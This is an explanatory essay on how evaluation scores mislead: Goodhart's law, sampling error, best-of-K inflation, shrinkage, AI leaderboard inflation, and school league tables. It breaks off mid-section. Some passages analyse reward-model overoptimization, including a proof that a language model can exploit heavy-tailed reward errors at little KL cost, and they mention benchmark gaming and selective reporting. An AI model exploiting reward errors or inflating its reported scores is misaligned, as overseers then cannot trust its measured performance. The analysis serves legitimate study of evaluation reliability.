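# When evaluation scores hide uncertainty and become targets

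## Goodhart's law and what a headline score leaves out

An evaluation is a way to find out how good something is. Schools examine pupils, governments audit universities, and AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most evaluations produce a headline score, the single number that people report and act on. This score can mislead because it leaves out how uncertain the measurement was, and because people who gain from a higher score try to raise it. Statisticians have mostly studied the first problem and social scientists the second, but each problem makes the other worse.

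Lines of code are a small example. When nobody's pay depends on the count, it gives some information about output, since a programmer who wrote two thousand lines last month probably did more than one who wrote fifty. When a manager ties productivity ratings to the count, programmers respond with long, repetitive code that may or may not be good software, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point out in their summer 2026 essay *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*. The count is as accurate as before, but it reveals much less about the work.

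### Three statements of the law

The usual name for this pattern, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money in the economy to try to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain adopted a new system in 1971, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. In Britain the formula for broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, failed within a couple of years of being estimated, while the formula for a narrower measure held up. The oil shock and a property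 crash could explain some general decline, but they do not so easily explain why the targeted measures broke down most.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

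Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar point about social statistics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that he arguably did so before Goodhart. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

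The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities. She was following Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern used exams as an example. The more a good result becomes an expectation, the less the exam distinguishes one candidate from another.

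Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities when an authority uses one to control the other. He hedged it with "tend to", and it doesn't imply cheating. Campbell said that the damage grows as an indicator is used more, and that teaching may get worse as test scores become less useful as a measure. Strathern's sentence is the easiest to remember but the least exact, because it applies to any measure and leaves out both Goodhart's hedge and Campbell's point that the damage depends on how much the measure is used.

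### Proxy, goal and pressure

The proxy is what an evaluator measures, and the goal is what the evaluator wants to know or improve. In the programmers' office, the proxy is lines of code and the goal is useful software. Optimisation pressure is any process that favours higher scores, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. Examples include training a system on the scores, tuning its settings, selecting among candidates and choosing which result to report.

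The evaluation pipeline is everything that turns a system's behaviour into a score. For an AI model, it includes the items (the questions or tasks), the prompts that word them, and the harness (the software around the model, including its tools and control loop). A grader then marks the output, and an aggregation rule combines the marks into one figure. Changing any of these parts can change the headline score even when the model stays the same.

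### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal to collapse. In their basic model, a "regulator" wants states of the world with a high value of the goal, G, but can observe only the proxy, M. The regulator therefore sets a threshold, c, and keeps the states where M is at least c. Raising c applies more optimisation pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship can then fail.

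The regressional effect is the mildest and, in their view, unavoidable. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scorers favours both merit and lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but anyone who expects that trend to hold fully for the drafted team will be disappointed. Even when estimates are right on average across all candidates, the top candidate's estimate is too high on average.

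With this effect alone, the top scorer is usually still the best choice, though not as good as its score suggests. Whether the problem gets worse than this depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If ξ is normally distributed, the resulting version of Goodhart's law is very weak. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme scores come mostly from extreme errors. M and G are then negatively correlated among the top values of M, so a higher score in that range tends to mean a worse result. Strathern's sentence is therefore close to true for some kinds of error and an exaggeration for others. The view of Gasser and colleagues that every metric inevitably decays under enough pressure is also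 an exaggeration, at least when the error is normally distributed and nobody is manipulating the metric.

Extremal failure occurs when pressure pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage well on ordinary days but read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear, and checking it only on ordinary days would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a formula that fits well in the middle of the data can fail at the extremes, where the terms its author left out are no longer small.

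In the causal case, someone changes the proxy but the goal does not improve, because the proxy was correlated with the goal without causing it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from machine learning. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are usually long. A reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score another model's answers, may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. This would not count as causal under Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition, because choosing among existing answers is not an intervention. The 2022 paper predicts that causal and regressional effects would look alike in its experiments.

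Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be legend, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that is said to have led people to breed cobras. In a documented case, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. The later ones may not show while optimisation is weak, so a proxy that has behaved well so far may still fail when optimisation increases. It is also hard to tell from a bad outcome which mechanism produced it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, treats the four mechanisms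 as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". To attribute a failure to one of them, an investigator needs evidence of the selection, extrapolation, intervention or adversary it involves.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

A headline score can mislead even when nobody is optimizing for it, because reducing many observations to one figure discards what the evaluator knew, or could have found out, about how reliable that figure is.

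The easiest of these uncertainties to quantify is the chance involved in selecting questions. Suppose an AI model answers 400 questions, drawn at random from a very large pool, and gets 300 right, for a score of 75%. A different 400 questions would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that random error. For n independent questions and a share p of correct answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.75 × 0.25/400), or about 2.2 percentage points.

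A confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error and designed to contain the true value at a stated rate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, in this case from about 70.8% to 79.2%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh sets of 400 questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. If a second model scores 77% on its own random draw of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that the second model is better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same passage carry less information than ten about different passages.

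Graders and prompts add a different kind of variation. Two examiners can give the same essay different marks, and rewording the instructions can make a language model do better or worse. Increasingly the grader is an LLM judge, a large language model that marks another system's output, and it too can be strict or lenient. Adding questions does not remove this variation. A judge that marks a certain style of answer generously will do so as much over 4,000 questions as over 400, and the confidence interval will shrink around a score that another judge would not have given. To see this variation, an evaluator has to change the grader or the prompt and score the answers again.

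It may also be uncertain whether the test measures the goal at all, a problem researchers call construct validity. A count of lines of code, however precise, would be a poor guide to a programmer's worth. Combining several tests into one overall figure adds to the doubt, because it becomes unclear what the total measures. A model may improve sharply in one respect while getting worse in another, and Gasser and colleagues argue that a single score conceals such trade-offs and invites overconfidence. Assessing this doubt requires outside evidence, such as how high-scoring people or systems perform at the real task, because no formula can convert it into an error bar.

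Readers of scores probably think less about the tested system's uncertainty about its own answers than about any other kind of uncertainty. Two students might each get 75 of 100 questions right, but one marks the 25 wrong answers as guesses while the other gives all 100 answers with equal confidence. They get the same score, though anyone who had to rely on their work would much prefer the first.

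Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This omission matters more as scores get closer together. They also cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the leading systems' scores had become hard to tell apart. The gap between first and second place can then be no bigger than the difference a new prompt would make.

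### From misreading to gaming

Suppose a buyer chooses the 77% model over the 75% model and finds it no better. If the evaluator ran an honest test and neither developer tried to game it, nobody deceived the buyer, who simply read too much into a small gap. The case is different if the developer of the 77% model tried twenty versions on the same questions and submitted the one that scored 77%, even though the published score is the same.

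The difference between the two cases does not always depend on anyone's intentions. Gasser and colleagues recount that OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently got into the model's training data. Training still favoured whatever raised performance on that data, so it put unintended pressure on the scores.

When uncertainty goes unreported, developers can more easily set out to raise a score without getting closer to the goal. If readers ignore chance variation from the test items, a lucky result earns the same credit as a real improvement, which gives developers a reason to keep retrying. If nobody asks how the score varies with the prompt or the judge, a developer can try several and report the highest result. When the test is only loosely connected to the goal, a developer can work on the part that counts towards the score and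 neglect the rest. And when confident wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can raise the score.

Reporting a score without its uncertainty also makes the pressure on it harder to detect. Readers can't judge whether a four-point jump is suspicious without some idea of how much the score varies by chance. A real improvement, a lucky draw and a tuned result can all produce the same four points. The people best placed to question the jump may not want to. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the outcome.

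Publishing a confidence interval helps with this up to a point. The range of 70.8% to 79.2% is valid only if the 400 questions were not used to choose the model. If a developer tests twenty versions on those questions and keeps the best, the formula gives an interval of about the same width, but its centre is probably too high.

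## How picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the winner

Scoring twenty versions of a model and keeping only the top result is called best-of-K selection, with K equal to 20. A buyer who scores ten models and quotes the winner's result is doing the same thing, and so is anyone who reads only the top line of a leaderboard. In simple cases, we can calculate how far the winning score exceeds the model's true score on average.

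### The best of K equal candidates

Write each candidate's score as its true quality plus an error, S = q + e. On a test of accuracy, q is the share of the whole pool of questions that the candidate would get right, and e comes from which questions happened to be on the test. Assume that the errors average zero, follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, and are independent from one candidate to the next. Assume also that all K candidates are equally good. The top scorer is then just the candidate with the largest error, and its expected score is

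q + σ × m(K),

where m(K) is the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). The largest draw is below some value x only if every draw is below x. If a single draw has probability F(x) of being below x, the largest therefore has probability F(x) to the power K, and averaging over that distribution gives m(K). It is 0 for a single candidate, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. The growth slows down but never stops.

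Suppose a test has 200 questions drawn from a larger pool, and each candidate would get 70% of the whole pool right. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. On average, the best of ten such candidates scores 1.54 standard errors, or about 5 points, above its true accuracy, so its score is about 75%. With 27 candidates, the average excess rises to about 6.5 points. Researchers traced that many private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard to Meta before one release.

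The usual 95% confidence interval for a single candidate lies wholly above the true value 2.5% of the time, when the error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The winner's interval lies above its true value whenever any of the K errors is that large, so it contains the true value with a probability of roughly 0.975 to the power K, which is 78% for ten candidates and 50% for 27. Adding questions reduces the inflation slowly, and the evaluator would need about 5,000 questions instead of 200 to bring the best-of-ten inflation below one point.

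### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a general result for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, a decision maker who always follows the recommendation will be disappointed on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, A, while the truly best option is B (they may be the same). A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Since B's estimate is unbiased, its overestimate averages zero, so A's must average zero or more. This argument does not need normal errors, independent errors or equally good options.

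The theorem is about the forecast and does not imply that the choice was bad. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, makes this point and notes that the mathematics resembles the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

Inflation is greatest when the candidates are equally good, although the choice between them then doesn't matter. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced. According to the corrected figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two because of an error in the simulation. At a spacing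 of one standard error, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. On the 200-question test, that spacing would mean three models with true accuracies of about 67%, 70% and 73%, and the winner's score would be 1.7 points too high.

Correlated errors also reduce the inflation. AI models usually take the same test, and an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores together without helping any one of them win. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation for equal candidates is the independent figure multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, an invented figure but not an unreasonable one for close variants of one model, the top score of ten would be inflated by 2.5 points instead of 5.

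### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. For test scores, the group average is a natural expectation.

Suppose the candidates' true qualities vary around a group mean μ with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ² and are independent of quality. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and the covariance between score and quality is τ². The straight line that best predicts quality from score therefore has slope τ²/(τ² + σ²), which gives the estimate

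μ + (S − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If quality and error are both normally distributed, this estimate is exactly the average true quality of candidates with score S. It stays correct for the winner because the evaluator picked the winner using the scores, which the estimate already takes into account.

An evaluator can estimate the fraction from the scores. Suppose ten models average 70% on the 200-question test, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The variance of the scores is 16. Chance in the choice of questions accounts for 10.5 of that (the square of 3.24), which leaves 5.5 for real differences between the models. The fraction is therefore 5.5/16, or 0.34, and a top score of 77% shrinks to 72.4%. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the fraction would be 0.84 and the same top score would shrink only to 75.9%. With just ten models, these variances and the corrected score are rough estimates.

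Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when all the candidates took tests of the same length, but it can when the lengths differ. Suppose the group mean is 70% and τ is 4 points. A score of 78% on 200 questions shrinks to 74.8%, while a score of 76% on 2,000 questions shrinks only to 75.6%, so the model with the lower raw score now ranks higher.

The difficulty, as Ben-Haim points out, is choosing the prior expectation. If a leading laboratory submits a model to a leaderboard full of student projects, shrinking the model's score towards the projects' average would probably be a mistake. Choosing the comparison group takes judgement, and a developer who dislikes the corrected score can always argue for a different group.

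### How large the inflation is on real leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation without choosing a prior. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from a benchmark, reranked the models on each one, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the benchmark's real size. The method keeps all the models' results on a task together, so it accounts for correlated errors between models.

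Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded one point on seven of them. The two largest estimates came from tests with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems and had 173 entries at the time, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The simple formula would have given nearly 5 points for 173 equal candidates with independent errors, so it can badly exaggerate the inflation on a leaderboard where most entries are far behind the leaders. An inflation of 0.9 points still matters on that benchmark, because seven of the 13 increases in its top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

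As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner again on the other half. The correction reduced the gap between the winner's two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73, averaged over the benchmarks. Both gaps are wider than they would be on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large. Xu and colleagues warn that the correction can go too far when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. It also accounts only for the luck of which tasks were on the test, not for leaked answers, selective reporting or a lenient judge.

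Picking the best of several prompts inflates the winner's score, just as picking the best of several models does. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for eleven language models on maths and law questions, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a weighted average over the shortlist, depending on the subject and the search method. That gap probably overstates the inflation, because some of it is a real advantage of the best prompt. The weighted average gives a prompt that scores ten points more than another only about a tenth more weight.

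For a closer comparison, they also picked the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they picked and scored on the same questions. Part of even that gap may come from choosing less well with half the data.

### Noise and bias

Scoring the winner again on fresh questions is the simplest remedy for lucky errors. The new error is unrelated to why the candidate won, so it averages zero. But a judge's leniency towards a certain style of answer carries over to the new questions. It therefore helps to write the error as e = b + n, where n is random noise that changes with each new test and b is systematic bias that recurs with the same grader or the same kind of question. Bias affects who wins only if it raises some candidates' scores more than others'.

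Suppose ten candidates all have a true accuracy of 70%. Noise has a standard error of 3 points, and the judge's bias for or against each candidate varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two are independent, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16), or 5 points. The best of ten therefore reads 1.54 × 5, or 7.7 points, too high. On average this excess divides in proportion to the variances, with 16/25 of it (4.9 points) due to bias and 9/25 (2.8 points) due to noise. What a second evaluation removes depends on who does the grading:

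| Second evaluation of the winner | Average score | Inflation left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 7.7 points |
| New questions, same judge | 74.9% | 4.9 points |
| New questions, different judge, biases correlated at 0.5 with the first judge's | 72.5% | 2.5 points |
| New questions, different judge, unrelated biases | 70.0% | 0 points |

The table assumes that every judge's biases are equally large. The judge in the last row may therefore still score this one candidate several points too high or too low, but it has no tendency to favour the candidate that the first judge favoured. A test or grader that the optimising process cannot see or learn from is called a held-out evaluator. The example shows why hiding the questions may not be enough, since a hidden judge can still share the first judge's biases. The developer also has to avoid selecting on the second score, because rescoring all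 ten candidates and reporting the best new result would inflate the winner's score again.

Shrinkage has the same problem. In this example, the scores have a variance of 25. An evaluator who subtracts the known noise variance of 9 will take the remaining 16 for real differences in quality and shrink the winner's score from 77.7% to 74.9%. New questions with the same judge would give the same result, which is still 4.9 points too high.

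*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in refugee placement. Several research groups have designed rules for matching refugees to cities so that more refugees find work. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city, so researchers train a model to predict it, choose the placements with the best predictions and report the predicted gain. A common safeguard is to split the data in half, choose placements with a model trained on one half and evaluate them with a model trained on the other. The second model doesn't share the chance errors of the first, but both can still be wrong in the same direction, for instance because they omit the same relevant factor.

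Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee population, modelled closely on a real one, in which no placement rule could beat random assignment. Evaluating rules with predicted outcomes still showed employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in the published studies. The researchers also sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, and all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. The simulation proves that the method can show a large gain where there is none, but not that the published gains were false. One of the refugee-matching groups has since produced estimates that don't use predicted outcomes. These estimates use the real results of people who happened to go where the new rule would have sent them, so they avoid the prediction model's bias.

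### When a few errors are very large

So far we have assumed normally distributed errors, for which the largest error grows slowly with the number of candidates. It roughly doubles, from 1.54 to 3.24 standard errors, as the number of candidates goes from 10 to 1,000. It grows faster under some distributions that produce occasional huge errors. If the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^−2.5, the typical largest error becomes about six times as large over the same range.

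In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that selecting ever more strictly on a measure can stop helping the goal, which is the weak form of the law, or start harming it, which is the strong form. They assume that the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error is independent of it. If the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises the average goal among the selected candidates until it levels off. If the error follows a power law, the average rises, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to its value without selection.

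These results describe what happens as selection becomes stricter without limit, and they don't show how strict it must be before the harm begins. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule of thumb that a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the goal should not be used to select less than about the top half of the candidates. But in one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the strong effect appears only when about one candidate in four million is selected. No leaderboard has that many entries, although an automated search over prompts or model outputs might.

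They also show that the result can be far worse if the error depends on the goal. The average goal can fall without limit even though the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. It is enough for the error to have its thickest tail where the goal is lowest. This constructed example shows that knowing the average and variance of a measure's errors does not make it safe to select on.

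Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the independence assumption, but only in two specific cases. In one, goal and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates whose score exceeds a high threshold, the average goal is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. With no covariance, this is the shrinkage fraction again. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates falls to zero, but the average goal keeps rising, so they call this case "benign". The 2024 paper, which classifies by the correlation, counts it as a very weak form of the law. Their assumption that the goal varies more than the error ensures that the fraction is positive. Without it, the fraction can be negative. With a = 9, b = 16 and c = −10, it is −0.2, so stricter selection makes the goal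 worse even without a heavy tail.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to go with the lowest values of the goal. Stricter selection then pushes the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. This is the opposite of the usual intuition about tails, but it depends on the link they chose between goal and error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers training as well as selection. Developers often train a language model to raise its score from a reward model, with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs are from those of the original. They hope that a model close to the original can't exploit the reward model's errors very much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the rewards of the original model's outputs have a heavy tail. For any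 average reward, however high, there is then a model that reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the true quality of such a model can be no better than the original's.

The proof moves a tiny share of the outputs to extreme rewards. Raising the probability of these outputs from p to α adds about α × ln(α/p) of KL divergence. To raise the average reward by 1 using outputs with a reward of 1,000, α has to be one in a thousand. If the original model reaches such rewards with probability one in a billion, the added KL divergence is 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014. As the rewards get more extreme, the KL divergence needed for the same gain keeps shrinking if the rewards have a power-law tail, but it grows if they have a normal tail, because extreme outputs are then so rare.

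They find the same divide when candidates are selected by a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, candidates above a very high threshold are on average no better than unselected ones. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises.

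These theorems show what can happen, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training finds the bad models. The rewards they sampled from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Whether the errors are light-tailed is a separate matter from the over-optimisation that other researchers have measured in reward models. Kwa and colleagues also think the independence assumption behind their reassuring results is probably false in practice.

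Occasional huge errors in test scores are more likely to come from bias than from sampling error. A percentage score cannot have a heavy tail because it stops at 100, and on a test of a few hundred questions, sampling error is close to normal unless nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Suppose that 2% of models have seen a test's answers in training and score 15 points too high, while the rest are equally good and have unbiased scores. The chance that at least one model has seen the answers is 18% in a group of ten, 42% in a group of 27, and 87% in a group of 100. On the 200-question test, such a model would nearly always come first, and adding more leaked questions would only make its lead look more certain.

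## School test scores and league tables

By the spring of 2002, nearly every American state used test scores to hold public schools accountable. California spent nearly $700 million on financial incentives in 2001, and teachers in the schools with the largest improvements received bonuses of up to $25,000. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 then required every state to test children in grades three to eight and to intervene in schools that missed their targets. These systems rated schools mainly on their average test results or on the improvement in those results. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, examined how much of these ratings reflected anything lasting about the schools.

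### How much of a year's change lasts

States used three measures. The level is the average score of a group such as this year's fourth-graders. The change is the difference between that average and the average for last year's fourth-graders, who are different children. The gain is the difference between the same children's average scores at the end of third grade and at the end of fourth.

All three depend on small numbers of pupils. The median elementary school had 69 pupils in a grade, and only 10% to 15% of the variance in pupils' scores lies between schools. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and an eighth of their variance lies between schools, school averages have a standard deviation of √0.125, or 0.35, and the average for 69 pupils has a standard error of √(0.875/69), or 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for an average school therefore runs from about the 27th to the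 73rd percentile of schools, close to Kane and Staiger's estimate of the 25th to the 75th.

Besides the luck of which children are in the year group, scores can be temporarily lowered by a disruptive pupil or a dog barking in the car park on the day of the test. To measure all such passing influences together, Kane and Staiger checked whether schools lost their improvements the following year. Suppose a school's score is the sum of a lasting part, which moves by a random step with variance u each year, and a one-off part with variance v. The yearly change then has variance u + 2v, because it includes the one-off parts of both years. Two successive changes share the middle year's one-off part with opposite signs, so their covariance is −v and their correlation is −v/(u + 2v). The correlation is −0.5 if all changes are transient and 0 if they all last. Doubling its size gives the transient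 share of the variance in yearly changes.

For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina the correlation was −0.37, so about 74% of the variance in yearly changes was transient. For yearly changes in the gain it was −0.45, which makes 90%. With a related method, Kane and Staiger estimated how much of the variance between schools did not persist, for schools of different sizes:

| Measure | Smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth of schools |
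|---|---|---|
| Level | 27% | 13% |
| Gain | 56% | 34% |
| Yearly change in level | over 80% | over 60% |

Score levels look the most reliable, but much of their persistence may reflect the families a school serves rather than its teaching. Gains and changes in scores are fairer to schools with poor intakes because they partly remove that bias. They are also much noisier, because the real differences between schools are smaller on these measures and the errors are at least as large.

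### Rewards and sanctions for small schools

From 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest average gains, giving their teachers a banner and a banquet. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, making schools in that group 23 times as likely to win as those in the largest tenth. Small schools were no better on average, but their average gains had over four times the variance of the largest schools'. This variation also put small schools at the bottom of the ranking, and all but one of the elementary schools to which the state sent an assistance team were among the smallest 40%.

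Large schools had almost no chance of appearing at the top or bottom of the rankings, so the award gave their teachers little reason to try harder. Kane and Staiger suggest ranking schools within size classes, as high-school sports leagues do, or setting the threshold near the middle of the distribution. North Carolina used a threshold near the middle for most of its award money, which went to about two-thirds of schools.

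Noise can also count against a school under some rules. To win one California award, a school had to meet a growth target overall and in every sizeable racial, ethnic or low-income group. If each group had an independent 80% chance of meeting its target (an invented figure), a school with one group would pass 80% of the time and a school with four groups only 41% of the time. In the smallest fifth of California's elementary schools, diverse schools were just over half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, although their scores had grown slightly more. The rule was meant to direct attention to minority pupils, but it gave districts a reason to segregate them.

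Early drafts of No Child Left Behind would have penalised schools for failing to improve every year. In North Carolina, then one of the most admired states in the country, the share of pupils proficient in maths had risen from 55% to 70% in five years. Yet over 98% of its schools would have failed, because fewer than 2% improved in both maths and reading in each of those years. A congressional committee rewrote the formula after seeing an analysis of this kind. Kane, Staiger and Geppert (2002) judged in *Randomly Accountable* that the final law fixed the most glaring problems but created others.

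Averaging a school's scores over several years predicts its later performance much better than a single year's score does. Kane and Staiger combined each school's past scores with weights that depend on how noisy they are, which is a form of shrinkage. The weighted average explained more than twice as much of the variation in schools' performance one or two years later as a single year's score did. In most cases, a simple average achieved more than half of that improvement. Newspapers had no such average in 1999, when Provincetown made the largest improvement in Massachusetts. The *Boston Globe* ran a long story on the town's new teaching strategies, and only a detailed table showed that 22 pupils had taken the test.

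### How many schools a league table can separate

In England the government published exam results for every school, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In *League tables and their limitations* (1996), the statisticians Goldstein and Spiegelhalter asked how many schools readers could tell apart using such a table. They used the 1993 and 1994 results for A-levels, the exams English pupils sit at about 18, from the non-selective state schools in one local authority. The schools had between 8 and 81 candidates a year, with an average of 44.

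They drew the intervals so that two schools differ significantly only if their intervals do not overlap. For two schools with the same standard error s, the difference has a standard error of √2 × s and must exceed 1.96 times that, or 2.77s, to be significant. Each interval therefore extends 1.39s on either side of the school's score. Ordinary 95% intervals are wider and can overlap even when the difference is significant.

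The two-year averages distinguished one school from the top six and another from the top four, but did not distinguish any other pair. The changes between the two years did not distinguish any schools from each other. Another study that Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite found the same for trends over as long as five years.

These were raw results, which depend heavily on the pupils' ability on arrival. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter therefore also used a larger analysis of 325 schools and colleges and 21,654 students, which adjusted A-level results for the students' exam results at 16. The adjustment changed many schools' rankings a lot, and the correlation between raw and adjusted results was only 0.59. But it did not make the ranking much more precise, since about two-thirds of the possible pairs of schools still could not be separated. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that such a table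 can identify a few schools at the extremes for closer study but cannot support a verdict on any one of them.

A parent choosing a school wants to know how it will do with other children, so its results carry sampling error, because last year's pupils are only one of many groups the school could have taught. There is no sampling error if the question is only how last year's pupils did, since the results cover all the candidates.

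In the same paper, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examine New York State's published death rates for heart surgeons' patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They simulated plausible true rates for 17 of the 87 named surgeons many times, ranked the surgeons each time, and could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half. In one year, 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the state's list to the other, compared with about 50% expected if the ranking were random.

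Patients' reported risk factors also rose after the programme began. Recorded congestive heart failure went from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, but recording a patient as sicker raises the number of deaths predicted by the formula, which lowers the surgeon's adjusted death rate.

### Checking gains against a second test

Chance errors largely cancel out across a whole state, so they cannot explain why statewide scores rise year after year. Children may be learning more, or schools may have become better at raising scores without teaching children more, as Campbell's law predicts. A New Jersey study from the 1970s shows how narrow a tested skill can be. It found that 86% of pupils passed when adding decimals set out one above the other, but only 46% passed when the decimals were side by side. A teacher who knows which layout the state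 test uses can raise scores by having pupils practise only that one.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for this kind of inflation in a large, poor urban school district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial exam that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, who had not been preparing for it.

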